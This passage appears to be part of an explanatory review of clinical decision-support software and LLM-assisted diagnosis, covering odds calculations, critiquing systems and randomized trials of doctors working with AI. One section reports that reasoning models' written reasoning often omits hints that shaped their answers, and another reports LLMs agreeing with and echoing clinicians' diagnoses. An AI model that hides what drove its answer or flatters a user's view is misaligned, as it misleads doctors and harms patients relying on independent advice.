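| The patient has the symptom | × 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A first test is negative | × 0.2 | 0.6 to 9 | 6.3% |
| What if we remove the symptom? | ÷ 3 | 0.2 to 9 | 2.2% |
| With the symptom, and a further test is positive | × 12 | 7.2 to 9 | 44% |
| With the symptom, and a further test is negative | × 0.1 | 0.06 to 9 | 0.7% |

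The software should show the doctor the ratios as well as the percentages. In this table, the symptom raises the probability by 15 percentage points, from 10% to 25%. If the software had applied the negative test first, the same symptom would have raised it by only 4 points, from 2.2% to 6.3%. The final probability is the same either way, but the number of points credited to the symptom depends partly on the order of the calculation. The symptom's ratio is 3 in either order, as long as the findings are independent in the way described earlier.

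Removing a symptom is also different from establishing that the patient doesn't have it. If nobody knows whether the patient coughs, the software should leave the cough out, which gives Y a probability of 2.2%. But if the patient definitely doesn't cough, that is evidence against Y, and with a made-up ratio of 0.5 the probability would fall to 1.1%. If the screen has only a single checkbox for each symptom, the software can't distinguish "no" from "not asked" and will answer some what-if questions wrongly.

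The doctor may also disagree with the starting probability. If she knows the patient has just come back from a place where 30% of people with this complaint have Y, she can change the 10% to 30%, and the same evidence then gives about 20%. A system that only lets her edit the symptoms gives her no way to enter this knowledge.

To recommend a test, the software also needs to estimate how likely each result is. The ratios of 12 and 0.1 correspond to a sensitivity and specificity that are each a little over 90%. Of 1,000 patients like this one, about 128 would test positive, and 57 of those would have Y. The other 872 would test negative, and about six of those would have Y.

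Whether the test is worth doing depends on what the doctor would do with the result. If she would treat Y at any probability above 30%, a positive result would lead to treatment. But if the treatment is so dangerous that she would want to be at least 60% sure, neither result would be enough to start it. The test would then be useful only for helping her decide to stop looking for Y, or as the first of several tests. Software that ranks tests by how much they reduce uncertainty, without considering treatment, can recommend tests that change nothing for the patient.

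"What if I gave a different treatment?" is much harder to answer than a what-if question about a finding, because the answer depends on what the treatment would cause rather than just what to believe about the patient, and records alone often can't settle that. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built a prototype for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. The doctor selects a treatment plan, and the software shows the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug. Any such feature can mislead because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively. A model that only learns patterns from past records may therefore show a higher risk for the more aggressive plan even if that plan helps.

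### From oracle to critic

MYCIN covered a narrow part of medicine, but the designers of INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh tried to cover all of internal medicine, as Miller, Pople and Myers recount in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*. A doctor entered the patient's findings, answered the program's follow-up questions, and received its conclusions.

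Miller and Masarie, who had worked on the program, later turned against this arrangement. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they compared it to consulting an oracle. The doctor brings a problem she can't solve, hands over the facts and waits for the answer. They thought this overambitious model was one reason so few doctors had accepted diagnostic expert systems.

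The objection would hold even for a fairly accurate program. A doctor who only supplies facts can't use the rest of what she knows about the patient. She can't tell the program that a finding is unreliable, or that she has already ruled out the disease it is pursuing. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the successor to INTERNIST-1, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), gave the doctor much more control over the interaction. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* (Miller, 2009) dates the start of the project to 1971, so the developers changed their minds after nearly two decades of work. The argument may explain poor adoption, but it doesn't show that doctors who control the program make better diagnoses.

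In a critiquing system, the doctor proposes a plan first, and the program comments on it. One early example was ATTENDING, which Perry Miller developed at Yale in the early 1980s. An anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems and a plan for the anaesthetic, and ATTENDING produced a written discussion of the plan's risks and the alternatives.

ONCOCIN, another Stanford program, advised on chemotherapy for patients whose treatment followed a research protocol. At first, it recommended a treatment. Its developers then adapted it so that doctors could enter their own treatment plan, and the program would comment on any important differences from what it would have recommended. Doctors then didn't have to override a recommendation that differed only trivially from their own.

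Douglas, in *Medical Critiquing Systems*, describes the aim of critiquing as checking human reasoning rather than replacing it. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critiquing for fields where nobody can put all the relevant knowledge into a program, or where users don't want to give up the decision. Both conditions apply when a doctor prescribes for a patient on twelve medicines. Critiquing also makes the doctor form an opinion before she sees the program's.

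A program that only comments on the doctor's plan may not mention a disease the doctor never considered. The doctor may also take silence as approval when the program had too little knowledge to judge. The program should therefore list what it checked and what it could not. A message such as "No interactions found among the eleven recognized medicines; one herbal product not checked" is much safer than a green tick.

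Typing a plan into a separate program would also take time, which was one of the LessWrong doctor's objections to the idea. But van der Lei showed in 1991 that existing medical records could contain enough data to generate useful critiques. In a modern hospital the prescription is already electronic, so the software can treat it as the proposed plan.

### Users who only supply the data

The oracle arrangement is based on the assumption that users contribute enough by carrying out tests and typing in the results. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, examined this assumption outside medicine by studying technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system's designers had assigned the technicians to gather data.

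That role was inadequate. Some instructions were too vague to follow without understanding their purpose, some situations lay outside the system's competence, and technicians sometimes had to recover from their own mistakes. In each case, the technician needed to know something about the equipment and take an active part in the diagnosis. The study analysed individual sessions in detail and did not randomly assign people to be active or passive, so some of the apparent benefit of being active may have come from being a better technician.

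Idaszak and Hulin (1989) varied how actively people took part in running an automated system. They were responding to a familiar problem in industry, where operators who only monitor a process become less able to detect, diagnose and correct its failures. The comparison with medicine has limits, because an operator watches one system all day while a doctor sees many patients and may consult the software for a minute at a time.

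The closest medical test comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood might attack the donor's red cells. She mixes the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells whose surface markers are known, and looks for reactions. If a sample with a certain marker doesn't react, she can often rule out the matching antibody. The work involves many small deductions, and one wrong exclusion can lead to the wrong answer.

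In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critiquing system for antibody identification on four cases. Technologists who used the system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those without decision support (p < 0.000005).

This is strong evidence that critiquing can prevent errors in a task with many checkable steps. But the p-value doesn't measure how many errors the system prevented. The control group also had no help, so a program that simply gave the answer might have reduced errors just as much. To show that an active technologist is better than a passive one, a study has to give both groups the same program and vary only how they use it. It should also include cases that the program gets wrong, since the argument for staying active depends mainly on those cases.

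Antibody identification also suits critiquing unusually well, because the technologist's reasoning is visible in the antibodies she excludes. Much of a doctor's reasoning is never entered into a computer. A program can comment on the antibiotic a doctor orders, but it usually can't detect that she ordered it because she misread an X-ray.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

When a program gives the answer first, an explanation is supposed to help the clinician notice when the answer is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate AI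 model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an explanation, which was a chest X-ray highlighting the regions behind the prediction.

The researchers also showed clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Compared with no advice, the biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The highlighted X-rays could in principle have exposed the fault by drawing attention to regions unrelated to the disease, but they recovered about 2 points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

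Newer work hasn't overturned this result. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the effects of explanations on performance as inconsistent across studies. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that lists of the most important factors behind a prediction often add to users' mental work without helping them detect errors.

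Zhu and colleagues tried to do better with AICare, a program already in use at the hospitals in their study. It predicts the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. The clinician sees a curve of the patient's risk from visit to visit and a list of the factors that contributed most to it. If she clicks on a factor, such as albumin (a blood protein), its history appears over the risk curve. An LLM adds a short summary and advice.

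Sixteen clinicians and trainees each assessed five cases with AICare and five from an ordinary summary of the record. The accuracy results cover eight of them, all at one kidney department. These eight gave 29 correct answers out of 40 (72.5%) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.619). The model alone was right on about 80% of the ten cases, so the study gives no sign of strong complementarity, in which the team does better than either the clinician or the model alone.

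The results differed by experience, although the groups were tiny:

| | Right with AICare | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 20 of 25 (80%) | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Three junior clinicians | 9 of 15 (60%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but screen recordings from nine senior and three junior clinicians suggest a possible explanation for the pattern. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current values about four times as often. The seniors took slightly longer with AICare than without it, whereas the juniors' average time fell from 111 to 75 seconds. With only three juniors, this drop could also be due to chance. The same features may have helped seniors test the model's conclusion and helped juniors reach a conclusion faster.

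With AICare, the participants found the work significantly less demanding and were significantly more confident in their answers. This isn't evidence that the program helps clinicians catch errors. If their confidence rises but their accuracy doesn't, they may become less willing to recheck their answers. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included cases that the model got wrong, but the accuracy figures combine these with the cases it got right, so they don't show whether the clinicians' questions led them to correct the model's mistakes.

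Explanations often fail, partly because many describe the model instead of giving the clinician something to check. Suppose a program shows that albumin contributed 30% to a patient's risk score. The clinician can't compare that with anything she knows, because no correct percentage exists outside the model. If the program instead shows that albumin fell from 38 to 29 grams per litre in two months, she can check the laboratory report, ask whether the patient has been eating, and decide whether the fall could have another cause.

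In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue more broadly that most decision support gives doctors a ready-made conclusion, and that explaining the conclusion does little to support their own reasoning. They give the example of two patients, one deteriorating and one recovering, whose measurements happen to match at a particular moment. A model that uses only those measurements will give both the same prediction and explanation, although one may be ready to go home and the other may need intensive care. The most useful question here is "what has changed since yesterday?", which a program can answer only if it keeps track of time.

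Sokol and colleagues also name two common errors that a program could help doctors avoid. Anchoring means sticking to a first impression despite later evidence, and premature closure means settling on a conclusion before considering all the necessary evidence. Neither is mainly a lack of knowledge, so a doctor who makes one may not benefit from more reasons for the answer she already favours. A better prompt would be "What doesn't fit this diagnosis?" Sokol and colleagues don't report an experiment that tests this design argument.

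Sivaraman and colleagues studied how different kinds of information affect doctors' thinking. They asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating difficult sepsis cases with various prototypes. The prototypes offered eight kinds of information, including unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done, and a recommended plan. Some information helped physicians resolve contradictions, and some made them consider alternatives. Physicians valued information more when it added to what they already knew and suited their immediate goal. These findings are useful for deciding what to display, but physicians can still make the wrong decision when they find the information valuable.

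A hospital can test whether its software's "Explain" button works by using old cases whose outcomes are known, including many that the software got wrong. Half the clinicians review the cases with the button and half without it. If the button helps, the clinicians who have it will correct more of the software's errors without overturning more of its correct answers. If they accept more of its answers, whether right or wrong, the button only makes the software more persuasive.

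### What to check when the reasons come from an LLM

When a doctor asks an LLM why it suggested pneumonia, the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. Its training data included many good explanations of pneumonia diagnoses, so it can write one whether or not those reasons affected its answer. The doctor also cannot check the reasons against the computation, which is a vast number of numerical operations that nobody can read as a chain of medical reasons.

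Some LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. This can improve the answers, but the written reasoning may omit something that influenced the result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which the models used a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Both models are now old, but a similar omission could mislead a doctor. If a referral letter mentions "probable pneumonia", an LLM may follow the letter and then justify its answer with the cough and the fever. The doctor would then mistake the referrer's opinion for an independent second opinion.

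A correct answer can also come with bad reasons. Lab Manager's *The Risks and Benefits of Integrating AI into Medical Decision-Making* describes a US National Institutes of Health test of GPT-4V, an earlier model that could interpret images. The model answered medical quiz questions with high accuracy but often made mistakes when describing the images and explaining its reasoning, even when its diagnosis was correct. A doctor who rejected every answer with a flawed explanation would have rejected some correct ones.

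For these reasons, a clinician should treat an LLM's explanation as a list of claims to check rather than a report of how the model reached its answer. For each medical claim, she should be able to open the source and see the passage itself, as the Shanghai pharmacists did with the package inserts, and check that it supports the claim and applies to her patient. For example, a guideline for healthy adults is a poor basis for a dose in someone with failing kidneys. Showing sources may also matter legally, since some rules on medical software depend on whether clinicians can review the basis for its advice.

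Claims about the patient need a link to the record. If the LLM bases its advice on a potassium level, the doctor should be able to see the value, unit and date with one click. She should also be able to see which documents the LLM received, because it can't take account of an allergy mentioned in a letter it never received, and its explanation won't show that the letter was missing.

The doctor can also test a stated reason by changing it. Suppose an LLM suggests heart disease in the athlete from the LessWrong thread and gives his slow pulse as the decisive reason. She can replace the pulse with a normal one and ask again. If the LLM still suggests heart disease with the same confidence, the pulse probably wasn't decisive. She can also keep the slow pulse and add that he is a professional athlete, which should lower the LLM's confidence in heart disease.

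Each test has to start in a new conversation, because the LLM might otherwise repeat its earlier answer to stay consistent. Each test also needs several runs, since the same LLM can give different answers to the same question. If it suggests heart disease in six out of ten runs with the slow pulse and five out of ten without it, the difference means very little. Doctors are too busy to do this for each patient, but the software could run the tests in the background, or the hospital could run them before it starts using the system.

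Asking an LLM "What about disease Y?" is risky because the model may take the question as a hint that the doctor suspects Y and give reasons to agree. In the odds calculation, asking about Y leaves its probability at 6% until somebody enters new evidence. This is a good reason to have the LLM interpret the question and a separate program calculate the answer, at least for diseases and tests with reliable likelihood ratios.

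The LLM can still introduce errors when it turns the notes into inputs for the calculation. The software should therefore show the doctor which findings the LLM extracted, and mark each one as present, absent or not recorded, before it displays any probabilities. If the LLM has recorded a patient's hiccups as a cough, every later answer will rest on that mistake, and the explanations will still look consistent.

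## Deciding who gives an opinion first and how opinions are combined

A doctor can read an LLM's diagnosis before thinking about the case, or work out her own diagnosis first and then compare the two. The hospital largely makes this choice for her by deciding at what point in her work the software appears. Four arrangements are common.

| Workflow | What happens | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
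|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to a chatbot | The doctor asks what she likes, when she likes | It needs no new software and suits any kind of question | She may ask badly, or not at all |
| Machine first | The program gives its list before the doctor writes hers | It's quick, and it suggests diseases before she has settled on one | She may adopt the list without thinking the case through |
| Clinician first | The doctor writes her answer, sees the program's, and keeps or revises her own | She has to form an opinion, and the hospital can see what she changed | It takes longer, and she may cling to her first answer |
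| Independent opinions with a synthesis | Both answer separately, and the program then lists where they agree and disagree | Each disagreement is a point worth checking | It only works if the two opinions really are independent |

Making the clinician answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the system's answer.

### Free access to a chatbot

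In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases with or without unrestricted access to GPT-4, an LLM from 2023. Both groups could also use Google and their usual medical references. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used the LLM scored each part.

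Doctors who could use the LLM freely had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave the cases to the same LLM, GPT-4, alone, its median score was 92%, and the adjusted difference from the doctors without it was 16 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

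These scores measure the quality of written reasoning. At most two of the scale's 19 points were for the final diagnosis, so a doctor who named the wrong disease could in principle still score 89%. *Surprise Findings About How AI Affects Doctor's Diagnoses*, an article by Barney from one of the participating hospitals, is therefore misleading when it calls the 92% "diagnostic accuracy". The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with the LLM (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). The doctors' final diagnoses may have improved, but the trial was too small to tell.

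Several differences may explain why the doctors didn't do better. The researchers had refined their own prompt before the test and always gave GPT-4 the whole case. The doctors had no training in writing prompts, and 29 of the 50 used LLMs less than once a month. They may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

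The same group ran a similar trial on treatment decisions, with 46 physicians in each arm (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*). Such decisions often have several good answers. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, and repeat scans for one who doesn't have long to live. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The scores look low because the graders' list included every answer an expert panel thought reasonable, and no physician writes down all of them.

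GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the assisted doctors this time. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from about 7 points in the doctors' favour to 9 points in GPT-4's, so either could have been better.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, says the two trials may have had different results because of the task, the information in the cases, the scoring or the way doctors used the LLM. The scoring is the most worrying of these because the treatment trial gave points for reasonable suggestions and took none away for bad ones, so a doctor could raise her score by copying a long list from the LLM. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain some of the gain. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which could have helped by itself.

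### Two opinions and a synthesis

If doctors gained little in the diagnostic trial because they consulted the LLM badly, a more structured workflow should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians, using the same six cases and scoring, in *From Tool to Teammate* (preprint June 2025, journal version March 2026).

GPT-4 had standing instructions for working with a clinician. It first had to analyse the case by itself, listing five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It then had to compare its answers with the clinician's and write a synthesis that listed agreements and disagreements, criticized both sets of answers, and invited the clinician to discuss it. In a made-up case of chest pain, GPT-4 might write that both lists include a blood clot in the lung, but that only the clinician listed pneumonia and only GPT-4 listed pericarditis (an inflamed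 sac around the heart). It might add that nobody has recorded whether the pain eases when the patient leans forward, which would support pericarditis.

In the machine-first group, 27 clinicians pasted the case into the system and could use its answers from the start. The synthesis was optional. In the clinician-first group, 43 clinicians answered using their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and read the LLM's opinion and the synthesis. They then kept or revised their answers.

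| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% |
| Clinician first, then machine | 82% |
| Machine first | 85% |
| Machine alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the machine alone, which seems to be the median (89.5%) rather than the average. Both teams clearly did better than unaided clinicians, but neither workflow differed significantly from the machine alone, so there was no sign of strong complementarity.

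The 75% comes from the clinician-first group's own answers before they saw the LLM's, so their gain of 7 points includes any improvement they would have made just by looking at the case again. A fairer test would also have had some clinicians review their own answers without the LLM. The machine-first group's gain of 10 points doesn't have this problem, since those clinicians answered only once.

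Doctors using either workflow scored higher than doctors with free access to GPT-4 in the earlier trial, who scored 76%. This is encouraging for structured workflows, but the comparison wasn't randomized. The clinicians in the later trial had more experience with LLMs and saw a live demonstration of how to paste in the whole case, and different people graded their answers. Pasting in the whole case may have mattered more than the synthesis, because an LLM can't use findings that the doctor leaves out of the question.

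In the clinician-first group, 14 of the 43 clinicians typed nothing beyond the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading the LLM's opinion. Much of the benefit of a teammate may therefore come from reading a good second opinion rather than from questioning it. The trial can't separate the effects of reading and questioning because the clinicians chose for themselves whether to ask questions.

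### Why the order made so little difference

The machine-first group scored 3 points higher than the clinician-first group, but the 95% confidence interval (CI) ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so the trial does not rule out an effect of order. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, the machine-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

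The difference was probably small partly because every clinician could consider the case, her own ideas and the LLM's list before she submitted her final answer.

Another possibility is that the clinician-first group got a worse second opinion. The instructions told the LLM to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but it had already received both. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The LLM's five diagnoses included all three of a typical clinician's first choices in only 3% of machine-first cases but in 48% of clinician-first cases, so the LLM was partly repeating many of the clinician-first group's own opinions back to them.

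LLMs tend to agree with their users, partly because their training rewards answers that people like. A clinician who first shows an LLM a poor list of possible diagnoses may therefore get worse advice than if she had shown it no list, and the LLM will also seem to confirm hers. She can learn something from its disagreement but very little from its agreement.

This is easy to fix by changing the software rather than wording the instructions more firmly. The software should send the LLM only the case, store its answer, and then use a separate conversation to compare that answer with the clinician's. It can get the LLM's answer before the clinician has typed anything, so she doesn't have to wait. It should also check that the synthesis is there, since the LLM left it out in 10% of the clinician-first cases.

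Even when the machine forms its opinion independently, a doctor who answers first may not stay independent in the final answer. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorders. PULSE listed the right disease first in 57% of cases, compared with an average of 35% for junior specialists. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's. Another three junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answers from the start.

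Final accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the doctors who answered first and 45% to 62% for those who had PULSE's answers from the start. But the doctors who answered first ended up agreeing with PULSE more closely. The correlation between their being right and PULSE's being right was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other group. If committing to an answer protected a doctor's independence, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps a doctor who sees two finished answers side by side picks one, while a doctor who reads the program's ideas along with the case uses them to work out an answer. But the study had eleven doctors in two groups with different levels of training, so differences between the doctors, rather than the order, could easily explain the pattern.

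### When doctors don't take good advice

A larger trial shows how much accuracy a team can lose when clinicians answer first and then keep those answers. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave complex kidney cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists in France. One group answered alone, while the other answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

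| | Correct diagnosis in the top three |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 37.2% |
| Doctors with GPT-5, before seeing its suggestion | 25.4% |
| Doctors with GPT-5, after seeing its suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The suggestions helped a great deal, but the assisted doctors remained almost 20 points behind GPT-5. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. After seeing the suggestion, doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appear to be all the answers that doctors got right at first, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so the risk from a wrong suggestion is probably higher than 1 in 69.

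The doctors who were expecting help started well below those who weren't (25.4% compared with 37.2%). Some of this may be chance, but a doctor who knows that an answer is coming may put less effort into her first attempt. If so, a clinician-first rule would get her to enter an answer without thinking it through. The low starting score also means that the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the two groups is the better estimate. Even that difference might be smaller in practice, because the doctors without AI had no reference works to consult, unlike the control groups in the two trials by Goh and colleagues.

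Training seems to help doctors use the suggestions. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians in a lower-middle-income country first took a course on AI. Those with an LLM then scored 71.4%, and those without one scored 42.6%. Experience may also matter. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that the improvement was much smaller when the lists were biased. The kidney trial found no clear difference by experience, but its subgroups were small.

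### Advice that doctors adapt

Unlike the decisions discussed so far, treatment decisions often let clinicians choose something between their own answer and the machine's. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied how 228 US critical care physicians used advice on sepsis. Each treatment plan combined a decision about fluids with one about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

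The program found the 100 most similar situations in past patients' records, grouped them by treatment, and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. In records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations appeared better overall than the doctors' own treatment decisions, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers chose complex cases for the experiment. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible plan beforehand without seeing the program's advice.

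Unaided physicians chose one of the best-rated plans in 47.1% of decisions. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did so in 56.3%, though always following it would have given only 31.8%. The gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so it doesn't prove strong complementarity. Still, it is impressive that such weak advice didn't make the decisions worse.

The physicians seem to have managed this by changing part of the plan. If the program recommended more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, for example, a doctor might give the fluid and hold back the drug. When the recommendation was poor, the share of decisions in which physicians chose a plan one step away from it rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it. When the recommendation was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians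 also became more likely to choose exactly the recommended plan, and this increase wasn't clearly larger when the plan was good, so some were probably just following it.

Physicians who saw two or three options to consider did about as well as unaided physicians (47.9%), while those who saw options to avoid chose a best-rated plan in only 42.9% of decisions. Many of those shown options to avoid said they would rather see what to do. The researchers had expected less direct advice to leave doctors more room for their own reasoning, but a single suggestion is easier to compare with one's own plan than a list of conflicting possibilities.

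If a hospital recorded only whether doctors accepted or overrode the program's advice, it would count a partly accepted plan as an override and wrongly conclude that the program had not influenced the decision. The log should therefore include the program's plan, any plan the doctor made before seeing it, and the final plan.

### Pooling opinions by rule

In all of these workflows, the doctor decides how much weight to give the machine's opinion, and she may give it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure of accuracy, the AI did better than 78% of them, but seeing its results didn't improve their average accuracy. The researchers found that the radiologists had given the AI's results too little weight.

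The alternative is to combine the two opinions with a fixed rule, so that nobody has to persuade anybody. For lists of diagnoses, the rule can give each entry a score:

score of a diagnosis = sum over all advisers of (adviser's weight ÷ rank on that adviser's list)

Suppose past cases justify a weight of 1 for the doctor and 1.5 for the LLM.

| Diagnosis | Doctor's rank | LLM's rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
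| Blood clot in the lung | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | not listed | 1 | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Heart failure | 2 | 3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The blood clot comes first, even though the LLM has the greater weight and ranked pneumonia first, because the doctor ranked the clot first and the LLM ranked it second. Under the same formula, the doctor can't change which diagnosis comes first if the LLM's weight is more than twice hers. Even a diagnosis that she ranks first and the LLM ranks second would then score below the LLM's first choice.

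Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, applied this rule to about 2,000 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis. They took the physicians' existing answers, asked each of five LLMs for its five most likely diagnoses, and matched different names for the same disease. They used a sample of the cases to set the weights and tested the rule on the rest. The physicians never saw the LLMs' answers, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust them.

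Combining one physician with one LLM gave better results than either alone (strong complementarity), even though most of the LLMs were more accurate than the average physician. When an LLM left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases. When both put a wrong diagnosis first, they seldom chose the same one, so correct diagnoses gained more support when their opinions were combined. The LLMs agreed with one another more often than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, which is a reason to add a physician rather than another LLM.

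This is probably the best evidence that clinicians still have knowledge that a machine lacks, but it may be out of date. Much better models have since replaced GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the five LLMs tested. Adding a physician helped the best LLM least and the worst one most, so the benefit could be much smaller now. A hospital would need to repeat the calculation with its own software and staff, and again after every update.

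Combining probabilities takes more care than combining ranks. Suppose a doctor and a program both start from a 10% chance of a disease, read the same positive test, and arrive at 50%. The team's answer should be 50%. But if the software that combines their opinions treats the program's opinion as new evidence and multiplies the odds again, it counts the test twice and gets 90%. Averaging avoids this mistake but gives a worse answer when the doctor knows something the program doesn't. If she has also noticed something that raises her estimate to 80%, the average is 65%, but her 80% is better because it uses everything the program had plus the fact it lacked. The remedy is to enter that fact into the program instead of averaging the two estimates.

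When the question is yes or no, a second doctor can settle disagreements between the first doctor and the LLM. Suppose the first doctor is right 80% of the time, the LLM 85%, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on the right answer in 68% of cases and on the wrong one in 3%. If the second doctor decides the other 29% and gets about 80% of them right, the team is right in about 91% of cases, and the hospital needs her for fewer than one case in three. But cases that cause disagreement are often hard. If she gets only about 60% of them right, the team's accuracy falls to about 85%, no better than the LLM alone. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing a similar arrangement in future experiments, with extra human advice sought only after a disagreement or when the first doctor is unsure.

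A rule that maximizes accuracy can still be bad for patients. A disease ranked fourth on the pooled list may need an immediate test because it could kill the patient within hours. Zöller and colleagues didn't consider the consequences of treatment. Until a study does, it is safer to use the pooled list to suggest diseases to consider than to make the decision. But a doctor who reads the list and then decides for herself can again give it too little or too much weight.

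### Why written cases favour the machine

Most of these results come from written cases. Someone has already talked to and examined the patient, chosen the tests and left out most of what didn't matter. An LLM receives the case as text, the form it handles best.

In preparing their diagnostic cases, Goh and colleagues replaced the medical term for one skin sign with "purple, red, lacy rash" so that the term wouldn't give the answer away. This made the case harder to diagnose, but the written case still included the rash. On a ward, somebody has to examine the patient's skin, notice the rash and think it worth recording. Zöller and colleagues took their cases from a platform whose editors confirm that each case contains enough information to support the right diagnosis, an assurance clinicians don't have with real patients.

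A made-up example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose an LLM is right in 90% of cases when it has the decisive fact and 30% when it doesn't, while a doctor is right in 80% and 30%. On written cases, which always include the fact, the LLM scores 90% and the doctor 80%. On the ward, the record contains the fact for only 60% of patients, but the doctor, who can talk to them and examine them, knows it for 85%. The LLM is then right about 66% of patients and the doctor about 73%, even though neither has become better or worse at reasoning.

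Some evidence suggests that realism narrows the gap. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine, in which LLMs beat humans in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. On real records, AI may also improve speed rather than accuracy. Qian describes a randomized study in which people who used AI to help screen cancer patients for clinical trials were about as accurate as people who read the charts unaided, but much faster.

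Experiments with written cases may understate how much a second opinion helps in practice. The doctors in these experiments had several undisturbed minutes for each case and knew that someone would grade them. A doctor at the end of a night shift might gain more from a second opinion. However, researchers also tend to choose difficult cases, where there is more room for improvement, so Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit.

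### What nurses, pharmacists and patients add

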